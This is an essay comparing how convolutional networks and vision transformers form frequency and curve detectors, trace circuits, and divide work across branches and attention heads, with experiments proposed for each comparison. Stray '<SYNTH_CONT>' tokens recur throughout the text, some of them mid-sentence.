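A direct test could combine the stimuli of Schubert and colleagues with the controls from the mouse study. Each image would have two halves, separated by a straight line at one of 24 orientations, 15 degrees apart. One half would contain fine texture that repeats about every four pixels, and the other would contain coarser texture that repeats about every 16. Further images would vary the ratio between these two spacings. Random noise limited to these frequencies would be better than stripes because each image could use a new sample, so no single edge would appear in all of them.

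The response measure has to exclude units that look at only one side. Let R(a | b) be a unit's average response with texture a on its preferred fine side and texture b on the other. A useful score is

D = R(fine | smooth) − max[ R(smooth | fine), R(fine | fine), R(smooth | smooth) ].

The table gives the responses of three hypothetical units. In the first, modelled on InceptionV1's circuit, each half contributes +1 if it has the preferred texture and −1 if it has the other, and a ReLU sets negative totals to zero.

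| Unit | Fine, smooth | Smooth, fine | Fine, fine | Smooth, smooth | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-low frequency detector | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detector of fine texture on one side | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary detector that ignores polarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first unit has a positive score. The second would also have passed a simple comparison between the image and its mirror image.

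Both halves of the image need the same average brightness and contrast, or an ordinary edge detector could pass the test. Smooth regions in photographs usually have less contrast, so a unit that detects strong contrast next to weak contrast would look like a high-low frequency detector on natural images. The experimenters should therefore also include images in which the smooth half has more contrast than the fine half. A true frequency detector would still respond more strongly when the fine half is on the same side as before. Two more sets of images, one with a step in brightness and one with a change in texture orientation, but neither with a change in frequency, would show how much the unit also responds to other kinds of boundary.

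The position of the boundary matters as much as the patterns on either side of it. Experimenters can move a vertical or horizontal boundary one pixel at a time across a full 16-pixel patch. When the boundary runs through the middle of a patch, that patch's token could detect the change on its own. When it coincides with the patch grid, every patch contains only one texture, so the unit has to use information that attention brought from other patches. Blurring the boundary would leak some of each texture into the neighbouring patch, so it would be safer to fade both textures to plain grey just before the boundary and to put the same grey strip in the single-texture images. Slanted boundaries always cut through some patches, so they can help to show that a family covers the full circle of orientations, but they can't separate detection within a patch from detection that relies on attention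 in this way.

The search should include the feed-forward neurons and autoencoder features of every early layer. Layer 4 is a third of the way through a 12-layer ViT, but a transformer could form the detectors earlier than a convolutional network does. If one percent of ViT-Base's 36,864 feed-forward neurons passed by chance, about 369 would be false detectors. The experimenters should use half of the noise samples to pick candidates and their preferred orientations, and the other half to calculate D. They should average D over samples and report it separately for each position of the line, since a maximum could come from one chance alignment.

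InceptionV1 should go through the same procedure first. If its fifteen neurons failed, the test would be too strict or its stimuli badly chosen. An untrained ViT would show how many units pass without any learning, which matters because many untrained neurons were selective for orientation in the grating experiments. If InceptionV1 passed and a trained ViT had a family of units covering the full circle, with positive scores even when the boundary lay on the patch grid, convolution would not be necessary for these detectors. If the scores were positive only when the boundary cut through a patch, the ViT would have a local version confined to 16 pixels. If several trained ViTs had no more such units than untrained ones did, that would be the first good evidence against the universality of any of the original findings.

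## Tracing how a vision transformer builds a curve detector

The universality claim covers circuits as well as features. The curve family in the supervised ViT supports only the part about features, because two networks can both have curve detectors but compute them in different ways. To compare the circuits, researchers need to know which earlier features activate a curve detector, where in the image those features must appear, and which features suppress it.

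### The curve circuit in InceptionV1

In InceptionV1, Gabor filters in the first layers combine into lines and small, rough curves, which then combine into the ten curve detectors of layer mixed3b. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the larger shape, so a detector for an arc with a 60-pixel radius adds up evidence from short lines and small curves at many points along the arc. Olah and colleagues noticed that when an early curve detector's orientation is slightly off, the weights from it are often largest on the side of the arc that it matches best.

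Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compare curve detectors at four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and show that the whole pattern of positive and negative weights rotates from one to the next. They chose these four for their clean weights, so typical weights are messier. Still, because of this rotation, anyone who understands one detector largely understands the whole family.

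The negative weights could also explain why the echoes, the weak responses to opposite curves in mixed3a, are gone in mixed3b. Suppose an early detector's response is 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and a later neuron has a weight of +1 on this detector and −1 on the detector for the opposite curve. The total is then 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the preferred curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the opposite curve, and the ReLU turns the negative total into zero. Without the negative weight, an echo of 0.3 would remain. Subtracting the opposite detector with equal weight cancels the even Fourier modes, which are the same after half a turn, and leaves the odd ones.

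Researchers can read this circuit from the weights because, as *Curve Detectors* explains, a neuron's input before the ReLU is the sum of the previous layer's activations, each multiplied by its weight. The reading is still approximate for many of these neurons, which are in branches with two successive sets of weights. Olah and colleagues produce the grids they show by multiplying the two sets together and ignoring the ReLU between them.

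The best evidence that the group understood the circuit is the copy they wrote by hand. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors. Its author chose the copy's roughly 50,000 parameters without consulting the trained network's weights. *Curve Circuits* compared the two sets of detectors on drawn curves and found that the handwritten ones approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. The handwritten detectors were less tolerant of changes in colour and texture. The algorithm therefore accounts for the trained detectors' preference for a shape, but some of their robustness must come from weights that the copy leaves out.

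### Gradients in place of weights

A vision transformer has no such fixed weights to read, because attention changes with every image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the Yonsei group's paper, instead uses gradients to estimate how much one feature affects another.

The method describes the residual stream at each layer with the features of a sparse autoencoder, plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Each feature is a node in a graph, and edges connect features in adjacent layers. The importance of the edge from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

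I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

where m is the quantity to explain and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. To explain a classification, the group sets m to the score of the correct class minus the average score of all classes. Suppose u is 3 units above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.4, and each unit of d raises the score by 0.5. The edge's importance is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. This estimates how much the score would drop if u went back to its median and could affect the output only through d.

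The search for a circuit starts in the last layer by keeping the k features that matter most for the class. In the layer before, it adds up each feature's edges to those k features and again keeps the top k. It repeats this back to the first layer. Earlier methods ranked a feature by its effect through all later features, so a feature could rank highly because of effects unrelated to the rest of the circuit.

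An image has about 200 tokens and each layer has thousands of features, so a separate calculation for every feature at every token would take too long. The Yonsei group instead adds up the effects over all tokens, which makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so it takes a few seconds per image. Gradients are noisy in vision transformers, so the group also corrects them by removing or rescaling some of the backward paths.

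### What the faithfulness scores measure

Faithfulness is the share of a model's output that remains when only the circuit is active:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

G is the full graph, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with no features selected. If m is 10 for the full graph, 2 for the empty circuit and 8 for C, then the faithfulness of C is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 75 percent. The group measured faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and summarized the results over a range of circuit sizes.

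| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features, older ranking, uncorrected gradients | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Selected features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected features do far better than random ones in all three models, so the method finds features that the classification depends on. The comparison with neurons is less informative, because the neurons again appear to be residual stream coordinates. The gradient correction also made a large difference in CLIP, where the new ranking alone raised faithfulness from 50.7 to 52.2 percent and the corrected gradients raised it to 82.3 percent.

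A circuit can reproduce the output without having the right internal connections. The Yonsei group also tested the connections by removing the selected features of one layer and measuring how much the selected features in later layers weakened, which they call causality. The full method scored between 53.8 and 54.8 percent in the three models, and random circuits scored between 31.1 and 35.6 percent. The selected connections are real, but the gap between the full method and random circuits is much smaller than it was for faithfulness. Later features evidently keep much of their activation even without the earlier features that are supposed to produce it.

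The causality score is more relevant to curves than the faithfulness score, because the claim about curves is about internal connections. But both scores are for circuits that target ImageNet classes, not curve detectors, so a faithfulness of 94.1 percent doesn't mean that the curve circuit explains 94.1 percent of a curve detector's response.

### From colour contrast to an upper-half curve

To trace a curve detector, the Yonsei group replaced the class score m with the activation of a single feature in the supervised ViT. They chose L3#801, feature 801 in layer 3, which responds to the upper half of a curve. Several colour contrast features in layer 0 contribute to L1#299, a line detector. Line detectors then contribute to L2#579, a curve detector, and both curve and line detectors contribute to L3#801.

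The Yonsei group calls this circuit "mechanistically similar" to those in InceptionV1. Both networks do use the same kinds of features, deriving curves from lines, and then more selective curve detectors from lines and simpler curves. This match wasn't guaranteed, since a ViT might, for example, have detected curves directly from colour patches.

However, the order alone is weak evidence. The early layers of this ViT contain mostly simple features such as colours and lines, so tracing backward from almost any shape detector is likely to end with them. The first step also matches less closely than it appears to. InceptionV1 detects lines mainly through Gabor filters, with colour contrast as a further cue. Olah and colleagues found that a line detector there is excited by a colour change across the line, whatever the hues, and inhibited by a colour change along it. For a closer match in the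 ViT, colour changes would need to have the same two effects on L1#299.

The residual stream creates another difficulty. Every layer adds to the stream without erasing it, so a feature in layer 2 can depend on a feature in layer 1 even if layer 2 computes nothing new. For a single token, with d active, the middle factor of the importance formula is

∂d/∂u = e_d · v_u + e_d · J v_u,

where v_u is the direction of u, e_d holds the encoder weights that read out d, and J is the derivative of everything the layer adds to the stream. The first term only measures how similar the two features' directions are. The second measures what the layer does. In InceptionV1 there is no such first term, because each layer computes its activations afresh.

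The Yonsei group found that many features joined by important edges have similar directions, and took this as a sign that the stream preserves features across layers. For the edge from the line detector to the curve detector, a large second term would mean that layer 2 helps turn lines into curves. If nearly all of the effect comes from the first term, the two autoencoders may be representing overlapping parts of the same signal as different features. The same applies to the edge from L2#579 to L3#801, where similar directions would be expected because both features are curve detectors.

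### What averaging over tokens hides

In InceptionV1, the connection between two curve detectors is a grid of 25 weights, and the shape they form is the evidence for the algorithm. The residual replacement model summarizes each connection with one number for the whole image. That number can show that lines matter to a curve detector, but not whether they have to lie along the curve. If someone cut an arch into short segments and scattered them, the average activation of the line features could stay the same.

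The gradient also doesn't separate attention from the feed-forward block, so the edge between L1#299 and L2#579 includes everything that layer 2 does. The group acknowledges that its method captures the roles of these parts only indirectly. We can't tell from this edge whether L2#579 joins lines from several patches or detects a small curve inside a single patch, which would require no attention. The group's tuning curves plot a feature's activation against the curve's angle, so they don't distinguish between these possibilities either.

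The method is also likely to miss inhibition between opposite curves, one of the main parts of the InceptionV1 circuit. A feature that is absent from most images has a median activation of zero. If the image shows only an arch, the feature for the opposite curve is also at zero, so u − u′ = 0 and the method assigns the edge zero importance, however strongly that feature would suppress L3#801 if it were active. A direct test would add the opposite curve's direction to the residual stream while the model processes an arch and check whether L3#801 weakens.

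Tracing one circuit also can't show whether the connections rotate from one curve detector to the next. If the ViT uses the same algorithm as InceptionV1, the line features that contribute to each detector should rotate with its preferred orientation. The Yonsei group already has a family of curve detectors whose tuning curves span the circle. Repeating the same trace for each one and plotting the orientation of the contributing lines against the curve's would test this.

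Gradients are estimates, so the final check has to be an intervention. The group did intervene in late layers, where they took seven ImageNet classes that the model partly recognizes by a misleading cue, such as graffiti for freight cars, and removed the feature for that cue. A score for telling the real object from the cue alone rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while the model's accuracy barely changed (84.9 percent before, 84.8 after). For the curve circuit, the equivalent test would remove L1#299 and measure how L2#579 and L3#801 respond to drawn curves. Removing an unrelated feature with similar activation could serve as the control.

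### Attention heads that follow a contour

*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, April 2026) examines the part that the residual replacement model bypasses. It investigates how vision transformers represent which patches belong to the same object. Gestalt psychologists had proposed that people use continuity for this, grouping elements that lie on one smooth curve. Tartaglini and Lepori tested whether vision transformers do something similar.

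The study used seven 12-layer models: DINO, DINOv2, MAE, two CLIP models and two supervised ones. The two CLIP models differ in patch size (16 or 32 pixels), as do the two supervised ones. The main stimuli were blobs with smooth, closed outlines, each filled with a random colour on a background of another random colour.

In the first experiment, each image contained two identical blobs. Tartaglini and Lepori trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to decide whether two patches belong to the same blob. For patch activations x and y, the probe computes

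σ(x W yᵀ + b),

where σ converts the result to a probability and W is a symmetric matrix learned from examples. Because the blobs were identical, colour and texture were of little help. The researchers then broke the outlines, either by rotating each patch in place or by shuffling the patches that contain a blob. The probes were regularly more accurate on intact blobs, but they stayed far above the 50.1 percent baseline on broken ones. Continuity is therefore one cue among several, including how close the patches are.

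The second experiment looked for the attention heads responsible. The researchers took one patch on a blob's outline and displaced it step by step, so that the outline lined up with the neighbouring patches at step t = 0 and was increasingly out of line on either side. At each step they measured how much attention the neighbouring outline patches gave to this patch, and kept the largest value, A(t). As a control, they repeated the measurement with the patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees, which keeps its pixels but breaks the contour. The continuity index is

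S(t) = max(1, A_original(t) / A_rotated(t)).

An index of 8 at t = 0 means that a head attends eight times as much to a patch that continues the contour as to the same patch after rotation.

All the models had heads with a high index, mostly in the first four layers. One such head, in layer 1 of CLIP ViT-B/16, has an index that peaks when the contour is aligned and falls off on both sides, like the tuning curve of a neuron. Tartaglini and Lepori repeated the measurement with open curves and with objects from ImageNet photographs. The heads' scores on different image sets had an average correlation of 0.664, so the preference is not specific to coloured blobs.

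The shape of the tuning curve helps to exclude the simpler explanation that a head only matches patches whose edges run in the same direction. The rotated control cannot test this, because a quarter turn also changes the direction of the edge. A small displacement leaves the direction unchanged, so a head of that kind should keep a high index when the patch is slightly out of line. Colour is harder to exclude with the blobs, because rotating a patch also puts the blob's colour next to the background's at the patch border, and a head that compares colours across the border would respond to that. The agreement with open curves makes colour less likely to be the whole explanation.

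Because the index is a ratio, it doesn't show how much information a head moves. A head that raises its attention from 0.001 to 0.008 has the same index as one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.8, but the first would hardly change the token that receives the information.

Tartaglini and Lepori therefore also removed heads, replacing the outputs of the five heads with the highest index in the layers before the probe with those heads' average outputs. This lowered the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones, and often did so more selectively than removing random heads. The main comparison uses the layer with the most selective effect in each model, which favours a positive result. The effect is evidence that the heads help to represent which patches form an object, but the experiment did not test whether they help to build curve detectors.

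### Could these heads join the pieces of a curve?

The layer order fits, since L3#801 is in the fourth layer and most of the contour heads have run by then. The models with contour heads also include a supervised ViT-B/16, the same design as the model where the Yonsei group traced the curve circuit.

But a contour head could respond to an arch, a cup and a straight line, since all three are continuous. Telling them apart therefore depends on what the head passes on. At the top of an arch with a 60-pixel radius, the edge rises at about 15 degrees in the patch to the left and falls at the same angle in the patch to the right. At the bottom of a cup, the left edge falls and the right edge rises. If one head attends equally to both neighbours and passes on only the direction of their edges, its output is the same for the arch and the cup, because it averages one rising edge and one falling edge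 in both cases.

A vision transformer could avoid this in at least two ways. One head could read the left neighbour and another the right, much as different positions in a convolutional filter have different weights. Alternatively, the neighbours' vectors could encode where the edge lies within the patch. In the arch, the neighbouring edges are about two pixels lower than the edge at the top, and in the cup they are about two pixels higher than the edge at the bottom. Adding a position embedding to each patch would not be enough, because the average would contain the same two directions and positions without linking each direction to its position. An earlier feed-forward block would first have to combine each patch's edge direction with its position.

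Researchers could test whether contour heads contribute to the curve features in the supervised ViT. They would draw arcs with a 60-pixel radius, shift them relative to the patch grid, and pick a token where a curve feature responds. They would then rotate the neighbouring patches by 90 degrees and leave the token's own patch alone. If the response didn't change, the feature would depend only on the token's own patch, and there would be no missing step to explain.

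If the response dropped, the next step would be to run the intact image again, but replace the outputs of the contour heads with their outputs for the rotated version. Let R be the feature's response to the intact arc, R_rot its response when the neighbours are rotated, and R_head its response when only the contour heads' outputs come from the rotated version. The share of the neighbours' influence that passes through these heads is roughly

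(R − R_head) / (R − R_rot).

With responses of 10, 4 and 7 in that order, the share would be 3/6, or half. Replacing the same number of other heads from the same layers, with similar attention to neighbouring patches, would show whether the contour heads matter more than similar heads. Small curves inside one patch would be another control, since a feature that detects them locally should not depend on the contour heads.

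The experimenters could also separate where a head attends (its attention weights) from what it passes on (its values). They would combine the attention weights from the intact arc with the values from the rotated one, then do the reverse. If only the values mattered, fixed attention to nearby patches would be enough, and the ViT would combine edges much as InceptionV1 does. If the attention weights mattered too, the content of the patches would determine which pieces the ViT joins. In that case, the two networks would have similar curve detectors but build them with different algorithms, because InceptionV1 applies the same weights to every image.

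## Branch specialization and the division of labour among attention heads

A few attention heads in the early layers of vision transformers follow contours, while other heads in the same layers do other things. This resembles branch specialization, the finding that related features in a convolutional network gather in one of a layer's parallel pathways. Whether the two are the same phenomenon depends on what causes specialization in branches and whether the same cause operates in attention heads.

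### Curves in one branch of InceptionV1

AlexNet's designers split the network in two only so that they could train it on two graphics processors. One half reliably learns edge filters and the other learns colour detectors.

In mixed3b of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the branch with five-by-five filters, which has only a fifth of the layer's neurons. If each neuron had landed in a branch at random, the probability of all 30 being in this one would be 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹ (*Branch Specialization* gives the odds as less than 1 in 10²⁰). In the previous layer, mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons. The odds of that happening by chance are less than 1 in 10⁸.

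These figures rule out chance, but the calculation assumes that the neurons are independent. Curve detectors are rotated versions of one design, so whatever draws one of them to a branch will probably draw the rest. Filter size is an obvious possible cause, because a five-by-five filter can match a longer piece of a curve than a three-by-three one. Voss and colleagues reply that the five-by-five branch of mixed3a specializes in colour and has no curves, even though the two layers contain similar features. Filter size is therefore not the whole explanation, although it may contribute.

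Voss and colleagues suggest that branches specialize because of a feedback loop during training, though they offer this as an intuition and did not test it. Each branch has more than one step, and no other branch can use its intermediate results. If the early step happens to form some line detectors, the later step can build curve detectors from them, which makes more line detectors useful in the same branch.

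To check whether the same grouping exists without branches, they turned to the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have none. They took the matrix of weights W between these layers, ignored the signs, and computed a singular value decomposition:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vector u scores the neurons in the first layer, and each v scores those in the second. Neurons with similar scores tend to have similar connections. The largest term separated colour from black-and-white, and the next seemed to follow spatial frequency. A version trained on Places365 gave similar results. These results suggested that a network with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. The group built one with four branches, which were roughly high-frequency black-and-white, mid-frequency mostly black-and-white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour.

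The decomposition is weaker evidence than the four-branch network because it would rank neurons along an axis even if they formed a continuum rather than separate groups. Also, unless one first subtracts averages, the leading vectors of a matrix without negative entries have no negative entries either, so they may partly measure how strongly each neuron connects to the other layer overall.

The evidence for consistency across models is strongest for the first layer. In AlexNet's later layers, Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters, which they found hard to tell from noise. They had the impression that branches for curves are common in other networks, but they carefully characterized only the one in mixed3b.

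### Why identical branches become different

*What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, a 2021 workshop paper, separated the effect of a branch's design from that of training. It used small networks that estimated two properties of striped patches. In one experiment, the properties were angle and average colour, and each network had a convolutional branch and a fully connected branch. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch came to handle angle and the fully connected branch colour. The error on angle stayed at 0.007 when the fully connected branch was switched off, but rose to 0.337 when the convolutional branch was off, the same as with both off.

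The researchers then used two identical convolutional branches, with angle and size as the tasks. The branches still specialized, though less completely. On angle, one branch alone had an average error of 0.05 and the other 0.27, compared with 0.008 for the whole network. Branches can therefore specialize without differing in design, although a difference in design predicts which branch gets which task. Specialization does depend on the training schedule. When the tasks alternated every ten passes through the data instead of every pass, both branches contributed to both tasks.

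Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, looked for the cause in gradient descent. They studied networks whose output is the sum of M identically designed branches, f(x) = Σ_k v_k(x), which differ only in their random starting weights. For a weight w in branch k, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂w = (∂v_k/∂w)ᵀ · (∂L/∂f).

The second factor is the same for every branch and shrinks as the whole network's answer improves. If one branch has already solved an example, the others therefore receive almost no signal to learn it. The first factor is specific to each branch, and when it is zero, small changes in the other branches do not affect that branch's gradient. Brokman and Gilboa conjecture that this holds for most weights and examples at the end of training, so each branch settles into its own solution. They support the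 conjecture with assumptions and experiments but do not prove it.

In one experiment, 16 small ResNets formed the branches of a single classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some branches specialized in certain classes, and others became almost inactive. Two of the most active branches split the images of horses, deer and birds, with one more confident on close-ups of heads and the other on whole bodies. No difference in filter size could explain this specialization.

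### Animal features in the later layers

Voss and colleagues had no full classification of neurons after mixed3b, partly because polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem there. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on layers mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder covered a whole layer, because features can spread across branches. Bozoukov then measured how much of each feature's decoder vector belongs to each branch's neurons.

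Most features in the five-by-five branches of mixed4b to mixed4e respond to animals. Many of those in mixed4b respond to animals in a particular pose or facing a particular way, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e respond to particular species. The five-by-five branch of mixed4a instead contains features for complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. Most colour features in mixed4d are in a one-by-one branch.

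The study is short and consists mainly of examples. Bozoukov did not classify all the features, so we don't know what share of the animal features each branch has. Many ImageNet classes are animals, so a list of features from any branch might include many animal features.

The measured concentration is also modest. In mixed4d, the five-by-five branch has 64 of the layer's 528 neurons and accounts for about 0.4 to 0.6 of the norm of the animal-part features. If this figure is the length of the branch's part of a feature's vector divided by the length of the whole vector, a vector with equal weights on all neurons would score √(64/528), or about 0.35. Squaring these ratios gives 0.16 to 0.36 for the animal-part features and 0.12 for the equal-weight vector. The animal-part features are therefore only partly concentrated in the branch, whereas the curve neurons of mixed3b are confined to one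 branch.

### What corresponds to a branch in a transformer

Attention heads, the nearest equivalent of branches in a ViT, resemble the identical branches of Brokman and Gilboa more than those of InceptionV1.

| | InceptionV1 branches | AlexNet's early halves | Attention heads in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Different filter sizes | Identical | Identical |
| Separate for | One block | Two layers | One attention step |
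| How outputs combine | Side by side | Side by side | Added together |
| Where the unit reads | Fixed positions around each point | Fixed positions around each point | Positions that depend on the image |

The gradient argument carries over almost unchanged. If u_h,i is the vector that head h adds to token i, and o_i is the sum over all heads in the layer, the gradient for a weight w in head h is

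∂L/∂w = Σ_i (∂u_h,i/∂w)ᵀ · (∂L/∂o_i).

The second factor is again the same for every head. Once some heads supply what later layers need, the others receive little signal to do the same.

The feedback loop carries over less well. A head has no sequence of layers to itself in which line detectors could feed curve detectors, because each attention step adds the head's output to the residual stream, where all later heads can read it. The nearest equivalent is a loop between where a head attends and what it passes on. For example, attending to neighbouring patches along a contour and passing on edge directions each make the other more useful.

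Since all heads start alike, a head's number doesn't indicate its function. Head 5 in one training run could have the same function as head 9 in the next, so a search for recurring roles has to match heads by what they do.

### Describing CLIP's heads in words

CLIP makes this easier because its image vectors can be compared with text. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that a ViT's final vector is a sum of everything its layers added to the class token. Leaving out normalization, the image vector of CLIP is

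M(I) = P z_cls⁰ + Σ_ℓ Σ_h Σ_i c_i,ℓ,h + Σ_ℓ P m_ℓ,

c_i,ℓ,h = α_i,ℓ,h · P W_ℓ,h z_i,ℓ₋₁.

Here P projects into the space that images and captions share, z_cls⁰ is the initial class token, and m_ℓ is what the feed-forward part of layer ℓ adds. c_i,ℓ,h is the contribution of head h in layer ℓ from token i. It depends on α, the attention from the class token to token i, and on W, the product of the head's value and output matrices. Summing c over all tokens gives one vector per head.

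Gandelsman and colleagues first measured which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet. Replacing all the feed-forward terms lowered the accuracy of ViT-L from 75.3 to 74.1 percent. Removing the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers also had little effect. These results cover only direct contributions, since earlier layers and neurons still determine the inputs to the late heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced the neurons' influence through those heads in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*.

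The TextSpan algorithm describes a head by choosing from 3,498 sentences, such as "An isosceles triangle". It first picks the sentence whose vector direction captures the most variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining sentences' vectors, and picks again. With 60 sentences per head, keeping only the part of each head's output that its sentences span gave 72.8 percent accuracy.

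For some of the 64 heads in the last four layers, the top sentences are about one property.

| Head in CLIP's ViT-L | Some of its top sentences | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Sepia-toned photograph; image with a red color | Colour |
| Layer 22, head 1 | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle | Shape |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Image with six subjects; the number fifteen | Counting |
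| Layer 22, head 2 | Urban subway station; cozy home interior | Location |

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the location heads on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds on either background. Models often rely on the background and misclassify birds in the wrong surroundings. Replacing the location heads' contributions with their averages raised ViT-L's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7 to 72.9 percent. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave 57.7 percent in the best of five trials. The location heads evidently carry much of the information about the background. In the larger ViT-H, the gain was much smaller, from 37.2 to 43.3 percent.

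The labels are less certain for other heads. The researchers named the roles themselves after reading the sentences. They had also added sentences to the pool on patterns they had already noticed, such as colours, which makes those roles easier to find. They acknowledge that not every head has a clear role.

*DeAR* (2026) applied TextSpan to the last four layers of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and scored each head by how far its descriptions concentrate on one attribute. It lists heads for shape, texture, colour and location, along with mixed heads, so the same roles appear in a second CLIP model, at least according to the same method.

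CLIP's convolutional networks each end with an attention layer, which allows a comparison with vision transformers. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that this layer has few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns, so each head encodes several. It breaks the output down further, into contributions from pairs of a neuron and a head. In a vision transformer, a head labelled "colour" may likewise encode several concepts, of which colour is only the most visible.

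### Head roles under other training objectives

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the method to models without a text network, including supervised DeiT and self-supervised DINO and DINOv2, by training linear maps that translate each component's contribution into CLIP's space. The translation is rough. In DeiT, they could compare the resulting descriptions with ones based on the model's own class vectors, and on average only 18.5 percent of a component's top ten descriptions matched exactly.

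The study found no simple pairing of heads with properties. Many components encoded the same property, and in the larger models, Swin and MaxViT, some components did not respond strongly to any property on their own but together encoded one well. As layers were removed from the end, CLIP and DINOv2 soon lost all their ImageNet accuracy, while models trained on ImageNet lost it gradually. DINO also lost accuracy gradually, although it learned without labels, so the redundancy that makes the loss gradual seems to depend more on the training images than on the objective.

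This redundancy is some evidence against the gradient argument, which predicts that parallel units should seldom share a task. However, Balasubramanian and colleagues compared components from different layers, which do not run in parallel. A later head can repeat an earlier head's contribution because the residual stream still contains it, whereas Brokman and Gilboa's branches could not read one another's outputs.

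The best evidence from repeated training runs comes from Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*. They trained 36 small ViTs on ImageNet, six for each combination of three depths and two objectives, DINO and supervised classification. They then grouped 144 heads from two late layers of the 8-layer and 12-layer DINO models by the similarity of their attention maps on video frames. Three clusters fitted best: 24 heads that attend mainly to faces, 92 that cover whole figures, and 28 that attend to the background.

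If the face heads were spread evenly across the 12 models, each model would have two among its 12 heads in these layers. The pooled totals alone don't establish this, since a few models could have supplied most of the face heads. Still, heads from separately trained models fell into common groups, the same kind of recurrence that made AlexNet's split interesting.

Attention in the supervised models was more dispersed and much less like human gaze. The architecture and photographs were the same, which suggests that the training objective matters. But the training recipes differed in other ways too. The supervised models used DeiT's default settings, which include CutMix, and Santiago Toledo and Martínez found that CutMix alone can change how far across the image early heads attend.

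Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, found a less clear division of labour among heads in self-supervised models. Averaged over ImageNet, the attention of most heads in the last layer of a DINOv2-style ViT-L concentrated on the centre of the image. On single images, the heads' attention maps were often similar or ambiguous. Adding two training losses that link groups of heads to regions of the image made the heads cover different areas. Overlap with objects in a segmentation test rose from 63.7 to 67.3 percent, while classification became slightly worse.

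These results don't necessarily conflict with the three clusters. Faces and bodies are both usually near the centre of a photograph, so averaging over a dataset hides the difference between a face head and a body head. The studies also examined different layers. But if an extra loss can add so much variety, ordinary training does not make heads as different from one another as it could.

Architecture matters as well. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, trained two 32-layer ViTs that differed only in their attention. One used full attention throughout, while the other confined it to separate windows in 28 layers. For each head and image, they calculated A, the probability that a random object patch receives more attention than a random background patch, and scored the head as

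S = max(A, 1 − A).

A head scores 1 if it always favours the object or always favours the background. The average was 0.606 with full attention and 0.577 with windowed attention. Among 16 published models, all 11 with full attention scored higher than the five with windowed attention. The differences are consistent but small. Because the score takes the maximum, even a head with no preference will average somewhat more than 0.5.

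### Confirmation, generalization or resemblance?

Attention heads would confirm the original finding only if they grouped the same features in the same way. *AttentionViz* reported a suggestive match in one ViT, with one head for colour and another for frequency and angle. These are close to the factors that Voss and colleagues found in early convolutional layers. CLIP also has heads for colour, shape and texture, but they are in late layers, far from where curve detectors form, and they summarize a whole image in terms that captions use. Nobody appears to have checked whether the curve features of a ViT depend mainly on one head.

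The two phenomena may also be unrelated. Branches differ in which features they compute, whereas the studies of DINO classify heads by where they attend. Two heads with identical attention maps can pass on different information. In a ViT, the feed-forward neurons form many of the features, and these neurons are not divided into branches. On this view, "specialization" is a loose term that would fit almost any network with several parts.

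The case for generalizing branch specialization to attention heads rests on a shared mechanism. Identical units whose outputs are added together receive a common error signal, and in experiments they come to do different things without being explicitly trained to. The same conditions hold for attention heads within a layer, which also differ in function, and some of these differences recur across runs. The parallel seems to me more than a coincidence of wording, though the redundancy in ImageNet models shows that the division is far from strict. The evidence supports the weak generalization that parallel units tend to divide the work. The narrower claim that they divide it by colour, frequency and curves is still untested for heads.

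### One measurement for branches and heads

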